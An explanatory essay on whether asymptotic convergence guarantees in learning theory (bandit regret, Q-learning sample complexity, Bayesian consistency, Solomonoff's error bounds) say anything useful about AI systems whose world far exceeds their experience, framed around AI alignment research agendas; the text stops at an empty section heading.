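# Do asymptotic convergence guarantees matter when the world vastly exceeds an agent's experience?

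## What does it mean to guarantee that a learner converges?

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a learner has some property in the limit of unlimited experience or resources, usually that it behaves optimally or believes the truth. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with data, contains many such proofs, some of which cover very general learners. These proofs guarantee nothing about any given finite time, so a learner can do badly for a thousand years and the proof is still correct. The limit may be close enough to matter for a program that plays the same small game millions of times. It is far less obvious that the limit matters for an AI system whose world is much larger than its experience, and which meets most situations once or not at all.

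The question bears on AI alignment, which Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. An aligned system therefore does what its designers or users intend, even in the many cases nobody has checked. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, training data fix a system's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions fit the same data while differing elsewhere. A proof about where learning leads is attractive because it might cover cases that no tester will ever see.

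### Agents, environments and rewards

Most of the proofs concern reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well things are going. In many models the environment also has a state, which is a description of its present condition that, together with the next action, is enough to predict what happens next. In chess, the state is the position on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves.

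A policy is a rule that maps every possible history of actions, observations and rewards to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. An agent's learning is part of its policy, because a single policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

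An agent that runs forever can collect infinite reward in many ways, so theorists usually discount later rewards, giving them less weight than earlier ones. The standard scheme multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward from the present on. Cohen and colleagues divide this by the total weight of all future steps, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range.

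Bayesian agents assign explicit probabilities to hypotheses about their environment. They start with a distribution called the prior and update it on what they observe to get the posterior.

### Two slot machines

The simplest setting in which a learner can converge or fail to converge is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, treats it as reinforcement learning without state, meaning that pulling an arm doesn't change the machines. In a two-armed example from Cohen and colleagues, one arm pays 1 with probability 2/3, the other pays 1 with probability 1/3, and both otherwise pay 0. The best policy is to always pull the better arm, which pays an average of 2/3 per round. The learner doesn't know the two probabilities and sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls.

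Suppose the learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. After those first trials it never explores, meaning it never takes an action that currently looks worse in order to learn what it does. The better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first trial with probability 1/3, and the worse arm gives a reward of 1 on its first trial with probability 1/3, so both happen with probability 1/9. In that case, the better arm's average is 0. The worse arm's average falls towards 1/3 with more pulls, but it always stays above 0 because it includes the first reward of 1, so the learner pulls the worse arm forever.

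The standard measure of this loss is regret. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines regret after T rounds as the expected total reward from always pulling the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the learner pulled. Here every pull of the worse arm adds 1/3 and every pull of the better arm adds nothing, so the unlucky learner's regret grows by 1/3 per round forever. Averaged over good and bad luck, regret is still at least about T/27, which is linear in T. Theorists normally count linear regret as failure and anything slower as success, because slower growth means that the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

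The failure could be due to the single trial or to the learner's complete lack of foresight. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies learners with some foresight. In its model, people arrive one after another at the same two arms, see all earlier results, and make a few pulls each for their own benefit, with a small penalty per pull. Each person has some reason to explore, because an early pull can improve a later one. But for any fixed number of pulls per person, there is a positive probability that the group abandons the better arm after finitely many tries, and expected regret again grows linearly.

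More time will not give the stuck learner the kind of data it needs. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) formalizes this with a decoy, an alternative world in which the arm the learner has settled on is the best one and pays exactly what it does in the true world. For example, a casino whose arms pay with probabilities 1/3 and 1/10 is a decoy for a learner stuck on the 1/3 arm, because a million pulls of that arm would fit this casino and the true one equally well. Prior knowledge can rule the decoy out. If the learner knew that the two probabilities sum to 1, it could infer from a long run on the worse arm that this arm pays with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, and it would switch. The example therefore has to assume that the learner doesn't know the numbers.

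### Converging eventually and doing well by a date

The usual remedy is to keep exploring, but less and less often. For example, the learner can try each arm once, then in each round t pick an arm at random with probability 1/t and otherwise pull the arm with the higher average. The probabilities 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the learner tries both arms infinitely often. By the law of large numbers, its averages then converge to 2/3 and 1/3. From some round on, the better arm always has the higher average, and because random picks also become rarer, the probability of pulling the better arm tends to 1.

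This is a strong asymptotic guarantee. Cohen and colleagues distinguish strong asymptotic optimality, where the gap between the learner's value and the best achievable value goes to zero, from a weak version, where only the running average of that gap goes to zero. A weakly optimal learner can keep exploring in bursts forever, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero.

The guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. On average, the learner explores in only about 13 of its first million rounds. If it had the unlucky start described above, the chance that it has still not retried the better arm is about 15% after 100 rounds, 1.5% after 10,000 and 0.15% after a million. Those figures are tolerable, but they come from a separate calculation about this particular learner, not from the guarantee. If the policy first pulled the worse arm a billion times, the asymptotic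 guarantee would still hold, even though regret would exceed 333 million by the end of those pulls.

A finite-time guarantee, by contrast, bounds a learner's error or loss after a stated amount of experience. Slivkins analyses a learner that tries each arm N times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded results strays far from its mean. In this example, it implies that the chance of committing to the worse arm is at most e^(−N/9), which is below 0.4% for N = 50. Over 10,000 rounds, the 50 exploratory pulls of the worse arm reduce expected reward by about 17, and the risk of a wrong commitment reduces it by at most another 13. Expected regret is therefore at most 30, compared with an expected total reward of about 6,667 for a gambler who knew the better arm from the start.

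Yet this learner has no asymptotic guarantee. It has a small but fixed chance of committing to the wrong option and never revisits that choice, so its expected regret is also linear over a long enough run. Proving a finite-time guarantee does not prove an asymptotic one, or vice versa, but one algorithm can have both. Slivkins proves finite-time bounds for learners whose exploration fades at a suitable rate.

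### Three families of result

The fading explorer belongs to the family of exploration-based convergence. In these theorems, a learner that keeps trying every action in every state ends up with correct estimates and then acts optimally. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run worth of each action in each state, and Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that people who say it converges usually mean convergence in this sense.

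A regret bound is an upper limit, as a function of time, on the total reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark. The figure of 30 in 10,000 rounds is a small example.

Bayesian consistency means that a Bayesian learner's beliefs, represented by its posterior, converge to the truth as data accumulate. If the gambler starts with a uniform prior over each arm's payoff probability, then after S payoffs in n pulls of an arm, the posterior mean for that arm is (S + 1)/(n + 2). One pull that pays nothing gives 1/3, and 67 payoffs in 100 pulls give 2/3. The posterior converges to the true probability if the pulls continue, but it stops changing when they stop, even if it is wrong. A learner that chooses its own actions may stop pulling an arm, so its beliefs about that arm may never converge to the truth.

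All three families lean on assumptions that the two slot machines satisfy almost by construction.

- Enough visits to everything. The bandit has two things to try. Leike observes that the typical algorithms rely on visiting every state many times, or even infinitely often, which is hopeless when the state is a video-game screen. Even a screen of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10^30 possible states.
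- Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The gambler assumes that each arm's payoff probability never changes. If the casino swaps the machines every night, the truth lies outside everything the gambler considers possible.
- No traps. A trap is a state from which the learner can never regain the reward that was available before. Theorists often exclude traps by assuming ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached again from every other. A bad pull costs the gambler 1/3 and leaves the next round as it was. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what can be proved about learning agents, contains a stark counterexample: two possible environments in which the first move leads to lasting bliss or lasting misery, with the moves reversed between them. No policy does well in both.

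The assumptions matter more in some theorems than in others. Regret bounds for bandits don't require infinite visits, and Bayesian consistency can hold for a passive observer, for whom traps are irrelevant. Leike's own work drops ergodicity but keeps realizability, on the grounds that realizability is a rather weak assumption if the class of candidate environments is large enough, such as the class of all computable environments.

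### What a guarantee might be for

UK AISI's alignment team has made asymptotic guarantees part of its research plan. The team uses the term for proofs that a process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as high-quality human data, training time and neural network capacity. It argues that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones, while full formal verification may be too hard. It wants to combine the proofs with evidence that training actually converges. Whether this or any other use of limit theorems succeeds depends on what the theorem is meant to establish.

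A developer might want to predict what training will produce. Someone who knows that the fading explorer ends up on the better arm can predict its eventual behaviour without watching any pulls. UK AISI hopes for a similar theory for neural networks, one good enough to predict the result of a given training configuration. However, a real training run stops, and the system is then used on inputs the run never contained. Does a theorem about the limit constrain what the system does then?

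Assuring safety while an agent is still learning requires a stronger guarantee, because what the agent does along the way matters as well as what it eventually learns. A regret of 30 in the bandit is compatible with 90 pulls of the worse arm, at any point in the 10,000 rounds. At a slot machine, it doesn't matter which rounds those are. UK AISI notes that continued training during use provides only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur, and in some settings a single error could do large-scale harm. Can any guarantee limit the damage an agent does while learning in a world it cannot fully explore?

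Guarantees may also help in choosing between designs, even if no design ever comes near its limit. UK AISI asks, for example, which choices of architecture or training algorithm make a model more likely to be helpful and which make it more likely to deceive. But a design that provably converges can be a worse choice than one that does not. For anyone with 10,000 rounds to play, the learner that explores 50 times and commits is a better choice than the learner that wastes its first billion rounds, although only the latter has an asymptotic guarantee. Are such reversals confined to contrived examples, or are they normal when the world is much larger than the learner's experience?

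## How much experience do exploration guarantees and regret bounds need?

The fading explorer at the two slot machines had to estimate only two averages. Q-learning extends the same idea to worlds with many states. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves its convergence theorem, the classic exploration-based guarantee, for any finite number of states and actions.

### What the Q-learning theorem requires

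Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. An agent with a correct table can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest entry for its current state.

When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes that one entry to

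(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, b)),

where the maximum is over all actions b. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Watkins and Dayan proved that if rewards stay within fixed limits, every entry converges to its true value with probability 1, as long as the step sizes meet two conditions. For each pair, the step sizes on successive visits must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both. The infinite sum lets an entry move away from any initial guess. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum would be finite, and half of the initial guess would stay in the entry forever. The finite sum of squares makes random noise average out. With a constant step of 0.1, random rewards would keep shifting the entry forever.

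Every step size is below 1, so the steps for a pair can only add up to infinity if the agent visits that pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition of the theorem. It is needed because the agent changes an entry only when it visits the pair, so the entry freezes after the last visit. With steps of 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an entry that freezes after nine visits is one tenth initial guess and nine tenths the average of nine noisy samples, and it would be exactly right only by luck. The error then spreads, because the agent uses the highest entry in s′ to update every pair that leads to s′. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under weaker conditions. A finite number of random rewards can always mislead, as the unlucky first pulls did in the casino.

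The theorem guarantees that the agent's table converges to the correct values, but not that the agent acts on them. An agent that acts at random forever satisfies the condition on visits, provided it can always get back to every state, yet its rewards never improve.

### From infinitely many visits to a number

A learner needs infinitely many visits to be certain, but only finitely many if it accepts a small error and a small chance of failure. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the early theory gives little guidance on how many because it let the number of samples go to infinity while the number of states and the planning horizon stayed fixed. Such an analysis treats a world with ten states the same as one with 10^30.

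For Q-learning on one long run of experience, the number depends mainly on three quantities:

- μ_min, the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair under the policy that gathers the data
- ε, the largest acceptable error in any entry of the table
- 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter (100 for γ = 0.99).

*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proves that about 1/(μ_min(1−γ)^5 ε²) steps are enough when ε is small, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) lowers the exponent of (1−γ) from 5 to 4. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for Q-learning, so the exponent cannot be lowered further for this algorithm.

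Suppose a world has a million states, ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. True values can be as high as 100, so ε = 1 means an error of 1% of the range. In the best case, the agent visits all ten million state-action pairs equally often, and μ_min is 10^−7. The newer formula gives 10^15 steps, or 100 million visits to each pair, and the older one gives 10^17. At a billion steps per second, the newer figure would take 12 days and the older one three years.

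Visits are rarely so even. Suppose that at each door in a corridor, one action leads to the next door and another leads back to the start. An agent that picks between them at random gets through 50 doors in a row about once in 10^15 tries, so μ_min is tiny and the bound is huge. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that if the policy never tries some state-action pair, μ_min is zero and the bound is vacuous. This can happen just because the policy rules out actions that clearly underperform.

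According to *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, the factor 1/μ_min is in general unimprovable. If a learner can get information about a state-action pair only by visiting it, the experience it needs grows with the number of states. At a billion visits per second, visiting each of the 1.3×10^30 states of the 100-pixel screen once would take about 4×10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Many of those states may never occur, and a learner can ignore the ones it will never meet. But 100 yes/no features, such as those pixels, describe very little of the real world, and every ten more multiply the number of states by about a thousand.

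### Bounding the loss along the way

The Q-learning bound limits the number of steps until the table is accurate, but not the reward the agent loses in the meantime. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) bounds that loss, called regret, for the UCRL2 algorithm. Regret after T steps is T times the best achievable average reward, minus the total reward the agent has collected, with no discounting.

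UCRL2 replaces random exploration with optimism. It records what each action in each state has led to so far. Among all the environments that fit these records reasonably well, it picks the one in which the best policy would earn the most. It follows that policy until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then chooses again using the updated records. The agent either earns a lot because the optimistic guess was right, or collects data that refute the guess.

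With high probability, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T), times a slowly growing logarithmic factor, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The bound grows with D because an exploratory move can take the agent to a poor region, from which it may need up to D steps on average to return. If the agent can enter a trap, meaning a region with no way back, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

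Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T, and a bound above T gives no information. For S = 10^6, D = 1,000 and A = 10, the bound without its logarithm drops below T only when T exceeds 34²·D²·S²·A, or about 10^22 steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take 370,000 years. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 per step with 95% probability takes even more steps, about 1.5×10^26 by Jaksch and colleagues' formula with the logarithm included.

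Most of this requirement comes from slack in the bound. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, there is an environment with the given S, A and D where expected regret is at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T). In the example, this lower bound applies from 10^10 steps on, and at 10^10 steps it is only 1.5% of T. Their two bounds therefore left open whether a learner could do well between 10^10 and 10^22 steps. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) then presented an algorithm whose regret grows like √(D·S·A·T), up to logarithmic factors. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, this bound becomes informative after about 10^10 steps, which take ten seconds instead of 370,000 years. Such formulas can omit a minimum sample size, though, and Chen and colleagues note that much of the earlier literature could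 prove sharp results only above an enormous one.

An uninformative upper bound is therefore no evidence that a learner will do badly, because the proof may be loose. But the lower bound applies to every algorithm, so a learner that has no knowledge linking one state to another cannot avoid its factor of S. With 1.3×10^30 states and the same D and A, √(D·S·A·T) drops below T only after about 10^34 steps.

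### The combination lock

The experience required by the results so far grows in proportion to the number of states, or to its square. The number of states can itself grow exponentially with the length of a task, so the experience required can too.

The standard illustration is the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a version in which the agent faces a chain of H states with two actions in each. The good action leads to the next state, and the bad one ends the attempt. The only reward comes after H good actions in a row. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2^−H, or about once in 10^15 attempts for H = 50.

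However, an agent that can see how far it has got can open this lock after at most H failures by returning to the furthest state it has reached and trying the action it hasn't tried there. Foster and Rakhlin use the example to show that random exploration can need exponentially many attempts, while optimistic algorithms need a number polynomial in S, A and H.

No algorithm can solve the lock efficiently if the agent gets no sign of progress. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) contains a version with only two states, one good and one bad. The agent can't see which state it is in. At every step before the last, it sees the same meaningless observation and gets no reward. At the end, a reward of 1 shows that it is in the good state. Each failed attempt therefore rules out only one sequence of actions. With A actions and m − 1 choices, there are A^(m−1) sequences,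 and any agent needs on the order of that many attempts. For a code of 20 decimal digits, that means 10^20 attempts, or about 3,000 years at a billion per second. A password prompt works the same way. More computing power per attempt doesn't help, because the agent lacks information.

This result is consistent with regret bounds that are polynomial in S. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) explains that a lock that needs only about H hidden states typically needs A^H states when the agent observes the state fully, so the number of states is exponential too. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a more elaborate lock that an agent cannot learn efficiently even if it can reset to other states.

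Locks are worst cases, and how often real tasks resemble them is an empirical question. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) collected 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables. They computed earlier sample-complexity bounds exactly for each environment. The bounds did not correlate well with whether deep reinforcement learning succeeded.

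A simpler property predicted success better. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed in environments where the action that is best when followed by random actions is also best when followed by optimal ones, and it tended to fail elsewhere. The combination lock technically has this property, since the good action is better even if random actions follow, but the advantage is about 2^−H, too small for any agent to detect in reasonable time. Worst-case bounds therefore predict performance on familiar benchmarks poorly. This offers only limited reassurance about much larger worlds, because Laidlaw and colleagues could study only environments small enough to write out as tables.

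### Counting something other than states

The usual reply to these calculations is that an agent doesn't have to learn about each state separately. A program can learn to recognize cats without seeing every possible image. In supervised learning, a learner choosing among N hypotheses needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of N, however many possible inputs there are. If a similar result held for reinforcement learning, the 10^30 states wouldn't affect how much experience an agent needs.

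This hope fails in its simplest form. In a theorem by Foster and Rakhlin, the learner has two actions and a list of S candidate environments that includes the true one. For S = 10^30, the natural logarithm of S is only about 69. Yet any algorithm's regret can be as large as √(min{S, 2^H}·T), up to a constant and capped at the maximum of T. The lock shows why a short description is not enough, since a list of all possible codes contains the right one but doesn't help anyone find it.

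The learner needs structure that makes evidence about one situation informative about others. In a linear bandit, for example, each action has d known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner has only d weights to estimate, so it can predict the rewards of all the actions by trying d well-chosen ones often enough to average out the noise.

The eluder dimension extends this idea to classes that are not linear. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, some two hypotheses nearly agree about all the earlier actions but disagree about this one. For linear rewards it is close to d. If the hypotheses are that exactly one of N actions gives a reward, it is about N, because an action that fails reveals almost nothing about the others. Regret bounds based on the eluder dimension are therefore useless for this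 class, though they are useful for linear rewards and both classes are easy to describe.

Tasks with many steps need stronger assumptions. Foster and Rakhlin report that even when the true Q-values are a weighted sum of d known features, some environments force any algorithm to incur regret exponential in the smaller of d and the number of steps H. To check a guess about a state's value, the agent has to know what happens if it acts optimally from there, which it hasn't yet learned to do.

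Low-rank models solve this with a stronger assumption, that the expected reward and the probability of every possible next state are both linear in the d known features. Foster and Rakhlin show that an optimistic algorithm called LSVI-UCB then has regret at most on the order of H·√(d³·T), times a logarithmic factor, over T attempts of H steps each. This bound does not depend on the number of states. With d = 100, H = 100 and a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, it becomes informative after roughly 10^10 attempts, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

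Bellman rank is more general still. It is the rank of a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average inconsistency over the states that the policy visits. The inconsistency at a state is the difference between the candidate's value for that state and the expected sum of the next reward and the candidate's value for the next state. If the rank is d, the rows for d suitable policies determine all the others, so the learner has only about d kinds of situation to explore.

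All of these bounds depend heavily on assumptions about the world. In a linear bandit, the features must capture everything that affects the reward. In a low-rank model, they must also capture everything that affects what happens next, and the learner must have them from the start. A bound based on Bellman rank requires that the world have low rank and that the class of candidates contain the true value function. If the world has no such compact structure, these bounds are no better than those for an ordinary table. Foster and Rakhlin note that a table is the special case of a low-rank model with one feature for each state-action pair, so that d = S·A.

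An agent cannot fully check these assumptions from experience, since they are meant to spare it from visiting most of the states where they might fail. If two states share the same 100 features but one of them is dangerous, the linear model makes the same predictions for both, and the regret bound no longer holds.

These algorithms also differ from the ones in common use. Deep reinforcement learning relies heavily on policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. Foster and Rakhlin observe that existing guarantees for these methods require data that already cover the relevant states, and that theorists know little about how the methods explore beyond tables and linear models. They also consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters for AI systems that start from powerful pre-trained models.

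### Q-learning without a table

Watkins and Dayan warned in 1992 that Q-learning may not converge correctly if it stores its estimates in anything other than a look-up table. Large problems rule out a table, because no computer can hold one with 10^30 rows. The deep Q-network, one of the most successful practical algorithms, is essentially Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning with such approximations is not yet fully understood, and it can be unstable even when the approximation is linear.

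The same work describes a modified version that limits the size of its estimates and updates its targets more slowly. This version is provably stable, and the number of samples it needs grows like 1/ε², but more data will not remove its remaining approximation error. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead gives a way to test whether an individual case is stable, based on how fast products of certain matrices can grow.

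Mehta and Meyn (2026) show in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that plentiful exploration does not guarantee a correct answer when standard Q-learning uses linear approximation. If the agent gathers data with a policy that ignores its current estimates, the equation that Q-learning tries to solve may have no solution or several, and the estimates can diverge. Earlier work had shown that the estimates stay bounded and at least one solution exists under a suitable policy that mostly favours the actions that currently look best and sometimes acts at random. Mehta and Meyn prove that even with such a policy, the algorithm can converge to the wrong solution.

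Mehta and Meyn's example has two states, two actions and two features. One feature is exactly the true Q-function, so the correct weights are 1 for that feature and 0 for the other. The agent keeps trying both actions in both states, but the algorithm still has a second stable solution, close to the reverse weights, at which the agent prefers the wrong action in one of the states. They ran the algorithm 500 times from the same initial weights, which they had chosen so that the runs would split about evenly between the two solutions.

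Purely random data led to the right answer in this example, but made the estimates diverge in another example from the same paper. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains the success, and suggest running the algorithm many times and keeping the best-performing policy. Longer training would not correct a run that has settled at the wrong solution, because that solution is stable.

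## What does Bayesian consistency promise a learner with finite data?

Q-learning keeps a single estimate of each value, so it can settle on a wrong one. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis it considers. The basic results on Bayesian consistency cover the most favourable case, where one of the hypotheses is true and data keep arriving whatever the learner does.

### Doob's theorem

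Joseph Doob published the most general of these results in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. Suppose that observations are drawn independently from a distribution determined by a parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, and that different values of θ give different distributions. Then the posterior is consistent on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. If θ is in that set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ, however small, tends to 1 as observations accumulate.

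Identifiability is the requirement that different values give different distributions. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) illustrates it with a learner who hears only the results of coin tosses and must say which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. With unlimited tosses, the learner would discover the direction of the bias but learn nothing about the coin's denomination.

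The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian never expects its probability for a claim to rise or fall on average, since it would already have adjusted for any change it expected. Its successive probabilities therefore form a martingale, and because they stay between 0 and 1, they converge with probability 1. An infinite run of data also gives the exact frequency of every outcome, which by identifiability determines θ, so the probabilities must converge to the truth.

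Under Doob's theorem, the learner should be certain of eventually finding the truth, but this certainty is relative to the learner's own prior and does not assure an outsider that the learner will find it. Miller repeats the standard criticism that the theorem holds even for a prior with all its weight on one value, although a learner with that prior is right only if that value is the true one. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior over finitely many parameters leaves only a set of zero volume where consistency can fail, but concedes that the theorem cannot establish whether a particular parameter value θ is in that set. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considers the theorem completely satisfactory if nature picks θ by a random process that the learner knows, but not enough if θ is fixed and the statistician chose the prior for convenience.

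### When data do not correct the prior

Freedman showed that Bayesian consistency depends heavily on whether the number of possible outcomes is finite. When it is, as with a coin or a die, the posterior converges to the truth if and only if every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. A gambler who gives every range of payoff rates some prior probability will therefore converge on the true rate as plays accumulate.

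When infinitely many outcomes are possible, giving positive prior probability to every neighbourhood of the truth is no longer enough to guarantee that the learner converges on it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, recall an example in which the observations follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, like the number of attempts up to the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. The prior meets the condition, yet the learner becomes certain that the parameter is 3/4. Freedman proved that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, then for any wrong distribution there is a prior that meets the condition and still makes the learner certain of that wrong distribution.

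The trouble comes from rare outcomes. At any time the learner has seen only finitely many kinds of outcome, but it has to draw conclusions about every kind. Two distributions count as close if they nearly agree about the common outcomes, even if they disagree greatly about the rare ones. If all the hypotheses near the truth are badly wrong about rare outcomes, every rare outcome that does occur counts heavily against them.

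Such failures are the norm in one mathematical sense. According to Diaconis and Freedman, the pairs of prior and truth for which the posterior converges correctly form a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets that are each full of gaps at every scale. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) prove in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* that arbitrarily close to any such pair there is a computable pair for which the posterior fails to converge correctly. The failures therefore do not depend on uncomputable priors or truths.

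Bayesians had objected that nobody would use priors like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a prior of a type that practising statisticians had proposed. Their task was to estimate a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior over error distributions is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading probability over all distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Suppose the true quantity is 0 and the errors have a certain distribution with three peaks, the highest at 0. In large samples, the Bayesian estimate is near a fixed number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The mean or median of the same measurements would converge to 0.

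This happens because the estimate behaves as if the errors followed a Cauchy curve. If every error were either +2 or −2, the best-fitting Cauchy curve would be centred near 1.73 or −1.73, and more data would only make the learner surer of those two values. Diaconis and Freedman smooth out a case like this to get their three-peaked distribution.

They proved their theorems for the limit, but expected the same oscillation in large finite samples when a problem has many parameters. They warned that in such problems the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data there is. For countably many outcomes, Freedman had constructed priors that are consistent whatever the truth is, and every prior has one of these close to it. But the statistician has to choose such a prior deliberately, because the data will not make up for a bad one.

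The exceptions to Doob's theorem have a total prior probability of zero, so a hypothesis with positive prior probability cannot be among them. So a learner with a countable list of identifiable hypotheses, each with positive prior probability, will eventually find the truth if the list contains it.

### Agreeing about the future

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked in 1962 when two people with different priors will come to make the same predictions. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains their condition, absolute continuity. Let P and Q be the two people's probability distributions over everything they might observe. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as they observe more. If Q is the true process,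 a learner with prior P eventually has nearly correct probabilities for everything still to come.

A learner always meets the condition if it gives the true process positive weight, but it may not if it only spreads its belief around the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over all biases. The true process gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 2/3. The learner gives that event probability 0 before the first toss and after every toss, so the two never merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. Yet the learner's probability for heads on the next toss converges to 2/3. *Compatible Measures and Merging* confirms that, in general, agreement about the near future needs a weaker condition than agreement about the whole future.

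Diaconis and Freedman show that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent for every possible truth if and only if anyone with a different prior would be certain that their beliefs would eventually merge with it. Merging here means agreement that ignores infinitely fine distinctions, like the one about exactly 2/3. None of these theorems establishes how long agreement takes.

### A budget of 1,000 bits

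Learners with a countable list of hypotheses also have a finite-time guarantee. Ray Solomonoff studied a learner with a list that includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Each environment has a prior weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. No program can compute this learner's predictions exactly, but there is a simple bound on its errors.

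The bound uses log loss. A forecaster who gives probability p to what then happens loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and about 20 bits for p = one in a million. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−1000. The learner's probability for any series of observations is a weighted sum of the probabilities its hypotheses assign, so it is at least 2^−1000 times the true probability. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true environment from the start by at most 1,000 bits.

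Solomonoff's 1978 version bounds the total expected squared error of the learner's probabilities by a multiple of K. For yes/no observations, the bound is K·(ln 2)/2, or about 347 in the example. So even if the learner runs forever, its probability for the next observation is off by more than 0.1 at most 35,000 times on average.

These are strong results. Over ten billion observations, the average excess loss is at most a ten-millionth of a bit. But the learner may lose the 1,000 bits at any time, including when accurate prediction matters most.

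Suppose a machine runs smoothly for a billion steps and then fails, because of a rule that adds 20 bits to the shortest program describing the machine. The true description, which includes the rule, has a prior weight of 2^−1000, and the description without it has a prior weight of 2^−980. Both make the same predictions for a billion steps, so the learner's observations in that time don't change the ratio of their weights. If no other hypothesis matters, the learner reaches the critical step assigning failure a probability of about one in a million. It may already have incurred 980 bits of log loss learning everything else about the machine, and it incurs the last 20 when the machine fails. Log loss also doesn't reflect what is at stake, so 20 bits lost on the colour of a lamp count the same as 20 bits lost on an explosion.

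A complexity of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, is also very low for a whole world. If the shortest program for the true environment takes up a gigabyte, the guarantee allows a loss of 8 billion bits. A forecaster who gives every yes/no observation a probability of 1/2 loses only 1 bit each time, so for the first 8 billion observations the guarantee is no better than that of blind guessing.

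### "Never" and "not tomorrow"

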